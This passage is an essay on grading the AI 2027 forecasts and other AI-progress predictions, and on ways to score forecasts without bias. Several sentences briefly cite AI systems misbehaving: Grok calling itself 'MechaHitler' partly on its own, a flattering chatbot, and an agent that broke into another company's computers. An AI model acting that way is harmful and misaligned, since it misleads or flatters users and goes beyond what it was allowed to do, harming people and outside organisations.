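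In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their forecasts for 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They checked whether events were following the detailed scenario they had set out earlier, estimated how fast, and adjusted their later forecasts to match. They concluded that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed.

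Some forecasts were too low and others too high. The forecast for the leading company's annualised revenue was $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was forecast to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent.

The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. Kokotajlo and Lifland got between 58 and 66 per cent when they averaged over categories, and a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 when they averaged over individual forecasts. They preferred the categories because seven of the 15 forecasts were about computing power. That is a sensible reason, and readers who disagree can use the other figures because AI Futures Project published both. Choosing the method before seeing the results would have been better still.

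They couldn't settle everything:

- They doubted that any company had used much more computing power in a single training run than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, but developers keep these figures secret.
- They had forecast that models in real use would no longer behave as alarmingly as some had in 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. xAI's chatbot Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked and partly on its own, and they weren't sure whether to count it.
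- They lacked good estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. After publishing the scenario, they decided that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. As one of them explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, their low grade on this measure mostly reflects the revised starting point, not a slower rate of change.

The same problem could easily affect the selection claims. A better honesty test might show in 2028 that the 2026 scores were too low, so the forecast should specify whether to compare new scores with the original 2026 scores or with corrected ones.

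In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. That figure isn't directly comparable with February's, because the update dropped some old forecasts, including the ones about mid-2025 test scores. It left a forecast about the largest Chinese company's computing budget ungraded for lack of data. The biggest error was about how much the public cares about AI. The chosen survey showed no progress, although AI seemed to the forecasters much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have picked another measure. They may be right, but anyone whose forecast has just failed on a measure has a motive to doubt it, so it helps to name a second measure at the start.

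They also announced that their later forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Stating this condition is useful, but they didn't say how large a slowdown would break the assumption. A strict reader could argue that the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 had already broken it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded themselves, as forecasters often do, which creates a risk of bias. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) reduces that risk by never editing a forecast after publication and by giving a reason for each verdict. It graded ten forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20 per cent if partial hits count as misses and 70 per cent if they count as hits. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) uses another safeguard, stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

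### Do numbers miss what matters?

Someone who worries about structural risk could object that these forecasts measure what is easy to count rather than what matters. Outside tests are easy to count, but a developer could arrange quick, undemanding ones. Companies could retire every model on schedule while people forget how to work without any model. Developers who know which numbers will be scored may also improve them without reducing the danger.

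The grading of AI 2027 gives this objection some support. A reader commented under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that test scores and revenue get rigorous grades, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Epoch AI also points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that people who expect equally fast progress on benchmarks can still disagree about when AI will match humans, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks mean.

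The best reply is that people already score structural arguments informally, using examples chosen after the fact, such as a flattering chatbot or an agent that broke into another company's computers. A forecast may use an imperfect measure, but both sides have to say whether they accept the measure before they know whom it will favour. If Hendrycks rejected every measure in the table of rewritten claims, he could propose better ones, and his choices would make it much clearer what he means by safety.

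A panel of judges can also score forecasts that don't depend on a count. A supporter and a critic could each choose one judge, let those two choose a third, and forecast how the panel will answer a question in December 2028, when it might be asked, "Would it be harder for most large companies to work for a month without AI than it was in 2026?" The judges would have to weigh interviews, accidents and company records, and they might get it wrong. But they could consider slow changes that no single statistic measures, and neither forecaster would be scoring their own forecast.
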